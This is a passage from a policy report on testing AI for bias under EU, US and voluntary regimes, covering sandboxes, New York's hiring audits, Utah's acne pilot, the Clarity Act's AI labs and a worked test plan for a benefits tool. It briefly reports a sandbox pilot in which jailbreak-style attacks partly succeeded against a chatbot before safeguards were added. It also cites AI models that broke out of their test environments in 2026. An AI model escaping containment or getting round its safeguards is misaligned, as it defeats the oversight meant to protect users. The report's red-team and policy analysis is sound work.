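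The test can last six months, with one extension of up to six more. People with suitable training and authority must oversee it, and the start-up must report serious incidents. The start-up also remains liable for any damage, and Article 60 does not give it the protection from fines that a sandbox does.

It must be possible to reverse or disregard the tool's recommendations. In hiring, this has to happen before the chain fills the job, because afterwards it can ignore a rejected applicant's low score but can't easily give that person the job. The chain could have recruiters review every rejection before making an offer, though this would use up the time the tool was supposed to save. Or recruiters could decide without seeing the scores, which would make the test a silent trial.

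Article 61 requires applicants' informed consent before the test. The start-up has to tell them the test's purpose and length, how to have a recommendation reversed, and that they can refuse or withdraw without giving a reason. Applicants who withdraw can also have their data deleted. The only exception is for law enforcement, when asking for consent would make the test impossible and the test has no negative effect on the people involved.

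The consent rule protects applicants, but it makes bias harder to measure. Suppose the tool shortlists 16% of a minority and 20% of everyone else, and the minority makes up 10% of applicants. Detecting this gap with the usual 80% power takes about 7,500 applicants. If only half consent, the chain needs 15,000 applications, or 2,500 a month over six months. A large supermarket chain may get that many, but most employers won't.

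Applicants who agree may also differ from those who refuse. People who have faced discrimination before might be less willing to let an experimental tool assess them, or they might prefer it to a recruiter. Because refusing must not harm an applicant, the chain must keep another way of assessing people, but those who refuse would make a poor comparison group. Randomly assigning consenting applicants to the tool or to a recruiter would give a much fairer comparison.

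Even a silent trial might require consent under these rules, because it tests the tool on live applications outside a laboratory. That would be stricter than the practice in American hospitals, where ethics boards have waived consent for silent trials.

A sandbox may avoid part of this problem. Article 61's consent requirement applies to tests outside sandboxes, while inside one the authority agrees suitable safeguards with the participants. The authority might accept a silent trial on all applicants, with clear notice and a right to opt out, if data protection law also allowed it. For bias testing, access to a complete set of applicants might be the best reason to join a sandbox. However, the Omnibus now requires the sandbox plan to include the real-world testing plan from Article 60, so some authorities may still require consent.

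### From a system's profile to a set of tests

An authority that wants evidence of bias, as well as legal discussion, needs to decide which tests to run. Buscemi and colleagues, most of them at the Luxembourg Institute of Science and Technology, built the AI Assessment Sandbox Configurator to help. It is free, open-source software that assembles a testing environment for each product. For the CV tool, it would work like this:

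1. The user fills in a questionnaire about the tool's risk category, its sector, its users, the people it affects, and the qualities to assess, such as fairness or robustness.
2. A language model turns the answers into a standard profile called an AI System Card, which the user can correct.
3. The user looks through a catalogue of tests, filtering by sector, type of system and quality, and chooses which to run. The authority can insist on a minimum set.
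4. The user decides which results each participant may see and how the report will present them.
5. The software runs the tests, converts the results to a common format and produces a report that can go into the authority's exit report.

For now, a technical tester and the company make the selection in step 3 together, using the profile as a guide. An automatic adviser is planned.

Mistakes in the profile could easily cause testers to miss a bias test. In internal use, the language model sometimes named the wrong sector or described the affected groups in too little detail. If the profile of the CV tool left out disabled applicants, the tester might never think to compare their scores. The researchers haven't measured how often these mistakes happen.

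The company also has an interest in choosing tests that its product will pass. Buscemi and colleagues acknowledge this conflict and record the chosen tests in the final report, so that the authority can see which ones the company left out. This helps only if the official reading the report knows which tests it should include. It would be safer for the authority to use its power to set a minimum set of tests, which for any hiring tool should cover shortlisting rates for each group.

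In October 2026 the catalogue listed ten tests, including bias detection for language models. The tests for conventional models cover classification, regression, unusual data, changes in data over time and explanations, but there is no separate bias test, so a start-up with a conventional CV-scoring model would have to add one.

The researchers tried part of the Configurator in a pilot run by EUSAIR, an EU-funded project that is preparing countries for their sandboxes. EUSAIR acted as the authority in this rehearsal for a national sandbox. The pilot tested an Italian start-up's chatbot that helps organisations write data protection assessments in English, French and Italian. The testers measured how well the chatbot resisted attempts to make it break its rules, and how well it completed assessments with different underlying models and in different languages.

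The first run found that a noticeable share of the attacks worked. The company added safeguards, and a second run showed an improvement. The fault was found and fixed before launch, as it should be in a sandbox, but the paper gives no figures for either run. The pilot also did not test for bias between groups of people. The testers ran both tests outside the Configurator and imported the results, so the pilot showed that the common format and the reports worked, but it did not show whether the questionnaire leads users to the right tests.

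Technical, legal and subject experts also interpreted the same results differently. In a bias test, they would probably disagree about which measure to use, too.

### Can the authorities cope?

Ahern identifies three challenges for the new sandboxes: capacity, coordination and making them attractive to providers. In the hiring example, capacity is a challenge because an authority needs people who understand employment, data protection, statistics and language models to supervise a bias test properly, and it must compete with companies to recruit them. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI regulatory sandboxes* (2026) warns that some national authorities may end up with more resources than others.

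Member states have a legal duty to provide enough resources, and small countries can share a sandbox. An authority can also bring in outside testers, as EUSAIR did. The Commission may supply tools and technical support but doesn't have to. These are reasonable ways to address a shortage of technicians, but they are less convincing as help with deciding what gap is acceptable, because an authority can't simply hand that judgement to a contractor.

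### Uneven national practice

The European Parliamentary Research Service also fears that companies will choose the most lenient sandbox. The Act could make this worse, because it calls for participation in any national sandbox to have the same legal effect across the EU. A start-up that spent six months comparing error rates in one country and a competitor that attended four meetings in another could both present exit reports that authorities must view favourably, even though the contents of those reports might be very different.

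The Commission is supposed to prevent this with an implementing act, a set of detailed common rules. It drafted the *Commission Implementing Regulation* (2025) and invited comments until 13 January 2026, according to its *Regulatory Sandboxes*. The EU's data protection supervisor, the EDPS (2026), commented in March. Buscemi and colleagues still described the rules as a draft in October. By then, the Omnibus had expanded the rules' required scope to include sandbox governance and the role of data protection authorities.

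The member states have also agreed on common principles for regulatory sandboxes of all kinds, *The Brussels Times* reported on 4 December in *Regulatory sandboxes gain EU-wide support, aiming to ease risks for innovators* (2026). In *National Regulatory Sandboxes*, Divissenko (2026) sees the Commission's proposal for these principles as a quiet attempt to simplify regulation from the bottom up and build a shared culture of innovation. That may well help authorities learn from one another, but the principles are a recommendation and don't deal specifically with AI, so they won't make two countries test a hiring tool in the same way.

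A small addition to the implementing act would do more. It could require every exit report on a high-risk system to state which groups the company compared, how many people were in each, which bias measure it used and what gap it found. Countries could still run their sandboxes differently, but a report with no bias results would be easy to spot.

### Reasons to join

A start-up that joins a sandbox gets free advice, some protection from fines and a document to show to customers, but it has to spend months with a regulator and reveal its tool's faults. Many of the Act's duties begin only when a tool goes on the market, after the sandbox has ended, so the start-up is protected from AI Act fines at a time when it has fewer duties to breach. The exception for tools already on sale is an even stronger reason to stay out of the sandbox. A start-up that skips it and launches in November 2027 avoids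 the high-risk duties until it changes its tool's design, while one that stays in the sandbox until January 2028 has to meet them from the day it launches.

Supporters can reply that customers will care about bias testing even where the law doesn't require it. A supermarket chain remains responsible under equality law for whom it interviews, regardless of when its software was launched, and it may prefer a tool that a regulator has watched being tested. This is probably the sandbox's best selling point for hiring tools, but it depends on the sandbox producing results for each group and on customers asking to see them.

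## United States law: required bias audits and sandbox exemptions

The EU's AI Act both requires checks for bias and provides for supervised testing. In the United States, the two have developed separately. New York City requires employers to get an independent bias audit before they use certain hiring tools. Utah relaxes existing rules so that companies can try a product on the public, and two bills in Congress would do the same.

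### New York City's hiring audits

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, covers software that scores, classifies or recommends candidates for a job or promotion. It applies only if the output substantially assists or replaces human judgement. The city's rules define this narrowly as relying on the output alone, giving it more weight than any other factor, or using it to overrule conclusions reached in other ways. An employer whose recruiters treat the score as one consideration among several can decide that the law doesn't apply.

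An employer that uses a covered tool needs a bias audit less than a year old. The auditor can't have helped build, sell or use the tool, and can't have a financial interest in the employer or the vendor beyond the audit fee.

The rules also limit the audit data, which normally come from the tool's results for the employer's real applicants. Employers can pool their records, but an employer that has already used the tool must contribute its own. If these records are too few for a statistically meaningful audit, the auditor can use test data but must explain why. An employer that has not yet used the tool has no records of its own, so its first audit depends on test data or on records from other employers, whose applicants have already been exposed to any bias in the tool.

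The employer must publish a summary of the audit on its website, with the source of the data, the number of applicants in each group, their selection rates and the ratios between them. It must also tell candidates who live in the city about the tool at least ten business days before using it. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish figures that show a large disparity and keep using the tool, although those figures may help a rejected applicant who sues.

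### A worked ratio

Auditors calculate the selection-rate ratio (each group's rate divided by the highest) by sex, by ethnicity and by the two combined. Suppose a tool picks candidates for interview from 1,600 applicants, all of them Black or White to keep the table short:

| Group | Applicants | Selected | Rate | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 800 | 250 | 31.25% | 1.00 |
| Women | 800 | 250 | 31.25% | 1.00 |
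| White | 1,200 | 390 | 32.5% | 1.00 |
| Black | 400 | 110 | 27.5% | 0.85 |
| White men | 600 | 180 | 30% | 0.86 |
| White women | 600 | 210 | 35% | 1.00 |
| Black men | 200 | 70 | 35% | 1.00 |
| Black women | 200 | 40 | 20% | 0.57 |

Federal guidelines from 1978 treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. The tool shows no disparity by sex, and its ratios by ethnicity are all above 0.8. Only the rows that combine sex and ethnicity show that it selects Black women at little more than half the rate of White women. Requiring these rows is the law's best feature, and Amsterdam's analysis of its welfare model included nothing similar.

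The ratio does not measure whether the tool picked suitable candidates. Suppose 300 of the men and 300 of the women would do the job well. The tool could select 225 of those men (75%) for interview but only 150 of those women (50%), fill the remaining places with unsuitable candidates, and still have a ratio by sex of 1.00.

For tools that give a score, the rules measure the share of each group scoring above the median. This can understate the disparity when an employer selects far fewer than half of applicants. If two groups of equal size have scores that follow bell curves with the same spread and averages a fifth of a standard deviation apart, about 54% of one group and 46% of the other score above the median, so an audit could report a ratio of 0.85. If the employer interviews only the top tenth of applicants, the selection rates are 11.7% and 8.3%, and the ratio falls to 0.70.

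The law does not require ratios for age or disability. The auditor can also exclude from the ratios any group that makes up less than 2% of the data (fewer than 32 people in this example), though the summary must still give the group's size and selection rate. A ratio based on so few people would be mostly noise, but the exemption means the audits provide the least information about the smallest groups.

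### Few employers publish an audit

For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster, Vecchione and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices telling candidates about a tool. Some of the 373 employers without an audit report surely had no covered tool, so a missing report doesn't prove that an employer broke the law. An outsider can't tell whether such an employer has no covered tool, has decided its tool falls outside the definition, or is ignoring the law.

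In December 2025, New York State's comptroller published an audit of the city's enforcement. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had examined 32 companies and found one that failed to comply. The comptroller's auditors examined the same 32 and found at least 17 potential violations. The department had received only two complaints in two years. When the auditors made test calls to the city's helpline about hiring tools, staff misdirected three-quarters of them.

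Complaints are a weak basis for enforcing the law because rejected applicants rarely know that software was involved, and employers may not have given them the required notice. Drawing on interviews with 16 auditors and other experts, *Auditing Work* (Groves, Metcalf and colleagues, 2024) also blames the definitions, which left vendors and employers to decide for themselves what the law covered.

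Few employers have published a bias audit, so the record is a poor test of whether audits work. It is better evidence that a law won't produce many audits if it lets employers decide whether they need one.

### Colorado, California and the federal retreat

Colorado's 2024 law would have gone further, requiring developers and users of high-risk AI to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination, and users to carry out impact assessments. The legislature postponed the law and then, in May 2026, replaced it before it took effect. The new law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and mainly gives people notice, an explanation of an unfavourable decision and a route to human review. These may help someone who suspects a mistake, but an explanation of one person's decision can't show whether outcomes differ between groups.

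California's employment rules, in force since October 2025, encourage bias testing without requiring it. If someone sues, a court can consider whether the employer tested, how well and how recently, what it found and what it did about the result. This gives employers a reason to test properly and act on what they find. Not testing can also count against them, which discourages employers from avoiding a test because they expect bad results.

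The federal government, by contrast, has cut back enforcement against unintended discrimination, which American law calls disparate impact. It works much like indirect discrimination in Britain. Most of the biases in this report would fall under it, because few developers set out to discriminate. In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give disparate impact cases low priority, and the agency that handles job discrimination told its staff to close the ones it had. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) has moved to drop disparate impact from its lending rules.

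An executive order can't repeal a statute, and Congress wrote disparate impact into employment law in 1991, so workers can still sue. In May 2025, a federal judge allowed a case against Workday to proceed as a collective action on behalf of applicants over 40 who say its screening software disadvantaged them. Lawsuits are a slow and expensive way to discover bias that a test could have found before launch. The audit New York requires doesn't cover age bias.

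### Utah's acne pilot

Utah lets companies try AI products under individual agreements that can relax state rules. According to *Utah is studying AI in the wild today* (Banta, 2026), the state's Office of AI Policy customises the oversight and studies where Utah might need more regulation.

On 5 October 2026 the state began a pilot in which an AI from Nolla Health issues new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. It can choose only from a short list of treatments applied to the skin. *Becker's Hospital Review* reported in October 2026 that oversight loosens in stages:

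1. For the first 100 patients, a physician approves every prescription.
2. Up to the 500th patient, a physician reviews the decisions afterwards.
3. After that, a physician checks a weekly sample.

Nolla's live pilot is careful. The product is low-risk, and the first stage should stop a bad prescription before it reaches anyone. The AI must perform well before it can operate independently, a requirement most hiring tools don't face.

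The stages depend on the number of patients, not on who they are, and none requires a comparison between groups. The 2024 statute behind Utah's agreements requires limits on a product's use and safeguards for consumers, but it does not require a comparison either. The state could add one to any agreement. Acne would be a good first case, because the redness that doctors look for is harder to see on dark skin.

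Suppose one patient in ten has dark skin. The first stage would include about ten of them. If the physician found no mistakes in those ten cases, the true error rate for the group could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. The first 500 patients would include about 50 with dark skin. If the AI's error rate for other patients were 5%, the reviews would reliably detect a difference only if its error rate for patients with dark skin were about 22% or more. Recruiting more patients with dark skin before loosening the oversight would help a great deal, and so would weighting the weekly sample towards them.

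A physician who only approves prescriptions may also miss people whom the AI wrongly turns away, since they have no prescription to approve. Amsterdam had the same problem with welfare applications that its model didn't flag. The physician would also need to see a sample of refusals.

### The SANDBOX Act

Senator Ted Cruz's *SANDBOX Act* (2025), a U.S. Senate bill, would create something similar for federal rules. A company could ask the White House's Office of Science and Technology Policy for a temporary waiver of agency rules, including guidance, to test an AI product or offer it to consumers. The office would forward the request within 14 days to each agency concerned, which would have 90 days to decide and could ask for 30 more. If an agency missed its deadline, the office's director would presume it had no objection. A company could appeal an agency's refusal to the director, who could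 also propose waivers that no company had requested.

The Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz Unveils AI Policy Framework to Strengthen American AI Leadership* promises safeguards against fraud and risks to health and public safety. The bill requires applicants to describe foreseeable risks and how they would reduce them. It specifically names risks to health and safety, economic damage, and unfair or deceptive trade practices, but not discrimination.

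Discrimination would be hard to classify as economic damage, which the bill defines as tangible, physical harm to a consumer's property or assets. A family wrongly refused a mortgage has not suffered that kind of harm. A lawyer might argue that discrimination is an unfair practice, and an agency could agree, but an applicant could still submit a complete form without mentioning bias.

Consumer groups also object to the length of the waivers, which could reach ten years according to the National Consumer Law Center (NCLC). The American Institute of Physics' tracking page, *SANDBOX Act of 2025*, lists no cosponsors for the bill and no action since Cruz introduced it on 10 September 2025. The bill still worries opponents, and a year later the Center for American Progress' *The SANDBOX Act Uses AI Policy as a Trojan Horse* (2026) attacked it as an unprecedented mechanism for deregulation.

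### AI labs inside a cryptocurrency bill

A narrower version got further as part of the U.S. Senate's *Clarity Act*, which is mainly about cryptocurrency. Section 10509 of the July 2026 text would have six financial regulators set up "AI Innovation Labs". In these labs, a bank or other regulated firm could run an AI product on real customers while its regulator waived or modified a regulation.

The firm would name the regulation and propose another way to comply. It would also have to explain how it would manage the risks and why the project would benefit the public or consumers, improve efficiency or competition, and pose no threat to the financial system or national security. If the firm showed that it was "more likely than not" to meet these requirements, the regulator would have to approve the project. The regulator would have 120 days to decide and could extend that by another 120. If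 it still hadn't decided, the project would go ahead automatically.

The EU also treats silence as approval for tests outside a sandbox, but that approval only lets a test begin under the existing rules. The stakes are higher here because silence would suspend an existing rule.

The House has its own bill, H.R. 4801, which passed the Financial Services Committee on 24 June 2026. *Sandbox or Quicksand* (Woodall, 2026), a critique for the campaign group Americans for Financial Reform, compares it with the Senate bill. The House bill asks applicants to describe any applicable risk assessments, testing and monitoring, but the Senate bill does not. For bias, that may be the most important difference between them, although even the House bill doesn't mention comparing groups.

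The Clarity Act stalled on 15 September 2026, when a Senate vote to advance it failed 49 to 50, short of the 60 votes it needed (CBS News, *Senate fails to advance Clarity Act amid Democratic concerns about crypto bill*, 2026). It was still pending in mid-November (Daodu, *Will the CLARITY Act Pass Before the New Congress Takes Over*, 2026). If Congress doesn't pass the Clarity Act or the SANDBOX Act before the new session in January 2027, the unpassed bills lapse and their supporters have to start again.

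### Would the trials produce better rules?

Supporters argue that regulators write better rules after watching a product in use. Akin Gump's *Chair Cruz Introduces “Sandbox” Bill/AI Framework*, a law firm's summary, says that under the SANDBOX Act, Congress would receive regular reports on how often agencies waived rules, to inform later policy. The Regulatory Review's *Will AI Regulatory Sandboxes Work?* describes the same argument in Europe, that regulators can see where risks arise and adjust their requirements.

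The argument has some force. For example, federal rules require a lender to give specific reasons for refusing credit, but it is unclear whether the usual wording suits a complex model. A lender could send half its refused applicants the standard letter and the other half a fuller explanation written by AI, then check which group understood the decision better. The result could improve the rule for everyone.

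But section 10509 wouldn't require a trial like that. It doesn't mandate a control group, a measure chosen in advance, or results broken down by ethnicity or sex. Regulators would report to Congress each year on the outcomes, with "aggregated findings, trends, and lessons learned" but without naming the firms.

Combining results across lenders could easily hide bias. Suppose two lenders each have 1,000 Black and 1,000 White applicants. The first approves 60% of its Black applicants and 70% of its White applicants, and the second does the reverse. Together they approve 65% of each group. A report that pooled their results would show no gap, even though each lender had a gap of 10 percentage points. Nobody outside the agency would know which lenders to ask about.

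The first report would also arrive before any project had finished. It would be due within two years of the bill becoming law, but firms could not apply until a year after the bill became law, and each project would have to run for at least a year after approval. Later reports could be more useful, but Congress would learn little about bias from them unless the agencies had asked firms to measure it.

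Evidence from existing sandboxes doesn't settle whether they lead to better rules or fairer products. Supporters often point to Britain, where firms in the FCA's original sandbox raised more capital than comparable firms outside it, according to The Regulatory Review. That gives start-ups a reason to join, but it isn't evidence of either outcome.

### Would customers lose their protection?

Opponents think gaining this knowledge would harm people who never agreed to take part. In August 2026, a coalition of 78 organisations asked senators to remove the labs from the bill. PYMNTS's *Coalition Opposes AI Sandbox Proposal in CLARITY Act* (2026) notes that the coalition didn't oppose AI in finance, but wanted firms to keep obeying existing law while trying it.

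Nine civil rights, housing and consumer groups made the case in more detail on 14 September. The letter, from Common Cause and others (2026), cites research by the National Fair Housing Alliance's AI lab, in which leading language models steered Black homebuyers towards areas with fewer economic opportunities. It then describes four scenarios that it says would all be legal under section 10509. The bill's wording supports some of them better than others:

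| Scenario in the letter | What the wording would allow |
|---|---|
| A lender ignores a customer's complaint that a property valuation was racially biased | Possible if the duty to respond comes from a regulation, but not if it comes from the housing statute itself |
| A mortgage lender stops collecting data on race and ethnicity | A waiver could remove the detailed reporting rules, though the statute behind them also calls for figures by race |
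| A lender refuses Black applicants who are as creditworthy as White ones it accepts | Still illegal under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and, for mortgages, the Fair Housing Act |
| A lender offers only expensive loans in Black and Latino areas, and better ones in White areas | Very probably still illegal under the same two statutes |

The difference comes from the word "regulation". The Senate's text lets firms seek a waiver of a regulation and limits how the six agencies enforce it, but it doesn't let them waive a statute. It also doesn't stop agencies from enforcing statutes, although Woodall writes that it would. Nor does it stop the Justice Department or a refused applicant from going to court, much as people harmed in an EU sandbox can still claim damages.

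This protects people better against deliberate discrimination than against unintended discrimination. The Supreme Court has held that the Fair Housing Act covers disparate impact, so mortgage applicants can rely on a statute. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which also covers car loans, credit cards and business loans, doesn't expressly mention disparate impact. Protection against it under that act has rested largely on a CFPB regulation, which a firm could ask to have waived. Since the bureau has moved to drop this protection, the waiver might change little in practice.

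The second scenario worries me most. If a waiver left regulators without data on race, they couldn't compare outcomes, and an applicant would struggle to prove that a lender had treated anyone differently, even though the protection would remain in the statute. A waiver could also help a bias test, since federal rules generally stop lenders outside the mortgage market from asking about race, except in certain self-tests. A lender could propose to collect the data under strict controls and publish the comparison. The bill would permit both kinds of waiver and gives regulators no reason to prefer the one that helps test for bias.

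The letter is right that customers would have little say. Section 10509 doesn't require a firm to tell people they are part of a test, ask for their consent or let them opt out. The EU's AI Act requires informed consent for tests outside a sandbox, and Utah's patients at least know they have asked an AI for a prescription.

Agencies would also find it hard to stop a project because of bias. The bill keeps their powers over fraud, market manipulation and unsafe banking. An agency could go to court if a project posed an "immediate danger" to consumers, but a gap in approval rates usually takes thousands of applications to establish, and a judge may not see it as immediate. According to the sponsors' summary, the U.S. Senate's *Section-by-Section Digital Asset Market Clarity Act* (2026), another section preserves existing consumer protection powers, but its purpose is to combat fraud and deceptive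 practices.

The letter's last argument, that nobody can test AI safely while regulations are suspended, is weaker. It is based on AI models that broke out of their test environments in 2026. Those were failures of technical sandboxes, which are meant to contain software. In the proposed labs, the software reaches customers by design, so a credit model could harm them without breaking out.

Regulators could fix much of this without a new bill. The Senate text lets them attach "any additional limitations or conditions" to a project, a power that Woodall dismisses too quickly. An agency could require each lender to report approval rates and errors by group, and to pause if a gap between groups exceeded an agreed limit. It could put these requirements in its lab's general rules, which the bill would require it to publish for 60 days of public comment. But the agencies would have to insist on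 these comparisons, and they are part of a federal government that has told its staff to stop pursuing disparate impact.

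## What ethics guidance and technical standards ask of a test

Where no law requires a comparison between groups, testers can still follow voluntary guidance. The best-known guidance comes from UNESCO, the US standards institute NIST, and two publishers of technical standards, the engineers' association IEEE and the international partnership ISO/IEC. All four ask developers to look for bias, but they leave nearly all the numerical choices to whoever runs the test.

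UNESCO's 193 member states adopted a nonbinding Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence in 2021. It calls for systems that may threaten human rights to be tested broadly before release, in real-world conditions if necessary. UNESCO's *Ethical Impact Assessment* (2023) turns the Recommendation into a long questionnaire, mainly for officials who buy AI.

NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023) covers all kinds of AI risk, while its separate 2022 guidance on bias distinguishes systemic, human and computational bias. Human bias includes filling a gap in the data by assuming that a person from a certain neighbourhood is a more likely suspect. NIST warned that the three kinds can be especially harmful in combination, particularly where developers lack explicit guidance. In comments on the draft, fair-housing groups including the National Fair Housing Alliance (NFHA) had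 pointed out that "bias" can mean racial bias, model bias or something else. They preferred to call a system that passed a test "non-discriminatory".

ISO/IEC's 2021 technical report 24027 describes ways to measure bias, and its 2024 specification 12791 describes ways to reduce it. IEEE's standard 7003-2024 asks developers to keep a "bias profile", a running record of the bias risks they considered and what they did about them.

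| | UNESCO | NIST | IEEE and ISO/IEC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which systems? | Those that may threaten human rights | Any, with most effort on the riskiest | Any whose developer adopts the standard; ISO/IEC 12791 covers only classification and regression |
| Which groups? | A long list, including race, gender, age, language and disability, and combinations of these | Those the organisation identifies as at risk | Those the developer identifies as affected |
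| Who tests? | The project team and its supplier, with outside review | Staff who didn't build the system, or independent assessors | The organisation applying the standard |
| What say do affected people have? | The team plans their involvement from the design stage | The organisation consults them as its risk tolerance requires | The developer identifies them and considers their interests |
| What result stops deployment? | The team describes the "extreme cases that would warrant immediate stopping" | A risk the organisation considers unacceptable | No general numerical limit |

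The last row matters most for a bias test, but a developer could not use it to decide whether a gap of 3 or 10 percentage points is too large.

NIST is now revising its framework. In July 2025 the White House told it to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. That instruction doesn't mention bias testing, so NIST could cut the passages on workforce diversity and keep those on measuring bias. If it reads the instruction broadly, it could weaken both. In 2025 ISO/IEC also published 42005, a standard on AI impact assessments. Like UNESCO's questionnaire, it helps an organisation think through a system's effects but doesn't set a limit on bias.

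### NIST's plan to test credit decisions

NIST once planned to make its guidance far more concrete. In *Workshop on Mitigating AI Bias in Context* (2022), Apostol Vassilev argued that calling for fairness alone leaves practitioners confused. Vassilev's team at NIST wanted to test complete decision systems in a laboratory, starting with consumer credit, and publish a free practice guide. According to ANSI's *Your Input Sought* (2022), tests of school and hiring decisions might have followed.

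The laboratory would have used Dioptra, NIST's platform for testing models and datasets, along with commercial and open-source tools. The team planned four scenarios:

- correcting the data before training
- correcting the model during training
- working with the outputs of a model whose inner workings are hidden
- studying people who make decisions with a model's help

Lenders would probably have learned the most from testing whether the biases of people and machines compound or cancel out, a question Vassilev raised in *Powerful AI Is Already Here*. Neither a replay test nor a silent trial can show this, because nobody acts on the model's output. A laboratory could run a paired test on loan officers, show the model's recommendation to a random half of them, and compare the gap in approvals with and without it.

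The project seems to have stalled before producing any results. NIST's *Mitigating AI/ML Bias in Context* (2022) announced the final project description that November and said that a public notice inviting companies to take part would follow "in the coming months". In 2023 Vassilev was still working through approvals and recruiting partners. NIST last updated the announcement in February 2025, and it still says the notice will follow in the coming months.

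No practice guide appears to have followed. The NIST centre responsible, the National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence, still says it is developing AI guidance with platforms like Dioptra, but the projects at the top of its *Artificial Intelligence* page concern security and cover cybersecurity risks, attacks on machine learning and the centre's own chatbot. Lenders have waited four years for the bias project's guide, though NIST may not have formally cancelled the project.

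### Scoring 46 frameworks for clinical AI

Medicine has far more specialised guidance. *Evaluation Frameworks for Clinical AI Incorporating Validation Strategies* (2026), a review by Diana Carolina López Medina and colleagues in Colombia, checked how much of it reflects UNESCO's principles. The team searched six databases and other sources up to February 2026, found 3,363 records and kept 46 documents. Two reviewers independently scored each document on ten principles, giving 2 points if it addressed a principle directly, 1 if indirectly and 0 if not at all.

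Only five documents scored 80% or more, and four scored below 10%. Of the ten principles, awareness and education scored highest, at 71.1%, followed by transparency (70%) and proportionality and safety (63.3%). Human oversight scored lowest, at 24.4%, and equity and non-discrimination fell somewhere in the middle.

These percentages appear to be shares of the available points rather than shares of documents, since no whole number of documents out of 46 gives 63.3%. A score of 50% could mean that every document touches on a principle or that half cover it fully. For human oversight, a score of 24.4% means that between about a quarter and a half of the documents mention it.

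The totals are even less informative about bias testing. If all ten principles count equally, a document could ignore non-discrimination and human oversight and still score 80%. One of the five highest-scoring documents is a guide to writing prompts for public health, which is listed in the review's table as having no evaluation framework. One of the four lowest explains how to report prediction models built on clustered data, such as records from several hospitals. Its guidance could help a tester discover that a threshold works at one hospital and fails at another, but it scores low on ethics.

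Of the 44 documents that dealt with more than ethics, only five earned the review's top rating for testing whether a model works beyond its original data. Only two of the 46 documents had themselves been tested empirically, for example by checking whether different people using the same tool reach similar scores. López Medina and colleagues acknowledge that they mapped what the documents cover and did not assess how well the documents work in practice. A hospital that follows a high-scoring framework therefore has little evidence that the framework will help it find bias.

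### A test plan for a benefits tool

Suppose a city receives 40,000 applications a year for a rent allowance, three-quarters of them from people who qualify. It is considering a tool that flags doubtful applications. The city would pay unflagged applicants the next day and check them later, while flagged applicants would wait three weeks for a caseworker. The main harm is delaying payment to someone who qualifies, perhaps long enough that they miss their rent.

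None of the general guidance supplies a finished plan. The following one combines its questions with choices the city would have to make:

| Part of the plan | What the city writes | What the guidance leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Pay people who qualify sooner. Try a shorter application form first. | Whether the benefit justifies using AI |
| Groups | Sex, age, ethnicity, disability and first language, plus combinations with at least 500 qualifying applicants | Which combinations to test, and how small a group can be |
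| Test | A five-month silent trial covering every application | Which kind of test to use |
| Measures | The false positive rate decides. The city also reports how many unqualified applicants the tool would pay. | Which measure decides |
| Tolerance | The 95% range for each group's excess over everyone else must stay below 5 percentage points | Every number |
| Data handling | Applicants can decline to give their ethnicity or disability. Two analysts can see the answers, and delete them once a live pilot confirms the result. | How long to keep the data |
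| Affected people | A panel of claimants comments on the measure and tolerance before the trial. The city publishes its reply. | Whether the panel can block the tool |
| Sign-off | The head of benefits takes responsibility. An analyst from outside the project confirms that the results meet the plan. | Whether the outsider can overrule the head |

The plan includes the shorter form because UNESCO asks teams to consider options without an algorithm. That question matters because a system can pass a bias test and still serve the wrong goal.

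UNESCO's list of 13 characteristics, from race to political opinion, is too long to test in full. Even if each characteristic had only two values, combining them in pairs would give 312 groups, and about 16 of those would show a gap by chance at the usual 5% significance level. The city has to choose which groups to test, ideally with help from people who know where problems are likely.

The measure also needs to be defined in words. The Commonwealth of Virginia's *AI Bias and Fairness Guidebook*, written for state agencies, recommends checking benefits systems for false negatives, meaning people who were refused when they should have been approved. The city's tool flags doubtful applications instead of approving good ones, so the similar mistake of delaying someone who qualifies is a false positive. If the city copied Virginia's label without its definition, it would test for the wrong error.

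### Choosing the tolerance

Claimants and officials can debate whether a tolerance of 5 percentage points is acceptable much more easily when it is expressed as a number of people. If a minority makes up 5% of applicants, about 1,500 of its members qualify each year. A 5-point gap would make 75 more of them wait than if the tool treated them like everyone else.

The trial would include about 625 qualifying members of that minority. If the tool wrongly flags roughly a fifth of qualifying applicants in every group, the 95% range is the measured gap plus or minus 3.2 points. The tool would therefore pass only if the measured gap were below about 1.8 points.

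That is strict, because a perfectly fair tool would fail to pass about one time in seven for a group this small. With three such groups, it would fail to pass at least one comparison more than a third of the time. The plan should therefore set out what happens when a result is inconclusive. If the range extends both above and below 5 points, the city could keep the tool silent and collect more cases. If the whole range lies above 5 points, the city should stop.

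Virginia's guidebook is unusual in suggesting specific limits, which is much clearer than asking the agency to describe an extreme case. Its examples include a selection-rate ratio of at least 0.85, differences in error rates of no more than 5 points, and no statistically significant difference. If a disparity has no legal justification, the agency can't deploy the system until it fixes the bias.

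But the example limits can conflict. In one of the guidebook's illustrations, a benefits system approves 58% of applicants aged 18 to 34 and 68% of those aged 35 to 54. Virginia says this needs investigation, but the ratio of the two approval rates is 0.853, which just passes the limit on ratios. With thousands of applicants in each group, the same difference clearly fails the limit on statistical significance.

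The significance limit is also easier to pass with a smaller test. Virginia recommends at least 100 people per group. With 100 qualifying applicants from each group, a tool that wrongly delayed 10% of one group and 20% of the other would pass this limit about half the time. Under the city's plan, by contrast, a smaller trial is harder to pass because it gives a wider range.

### How much should testers decide for themselves?

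There is a good case for letting testers choose their own limits. Vassilev points out that a mortgage involves much more money and scrutiny than a car loan, and that ideas of fair lending have changed over time. A system whose wrong flags delay a payment by three weeks shouldn't have the same limit as one whose wrong flags lead to detention. UNESCO also has to write for countries with very different laws, populations and records. A single limit would be too strict for some uses and too lenient for others, and developers would probably treat it as a target.

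However, the organisation that chooses the limit often wants the system to pass. Suppose the city's trial finds that the tool would wrongly delay 18% of qualifying applicants from the majority and 22% from a minority. Three teams could assess this result differently and all say they had followed the guidance. One could report a gap of 4 points, which is under a limit of 5. Another could report that 82% and 78% avoided a delay, a ratio of 0.95. The third could report that the minority was 22% more likely to be wrongly delayed, and reject the tool.

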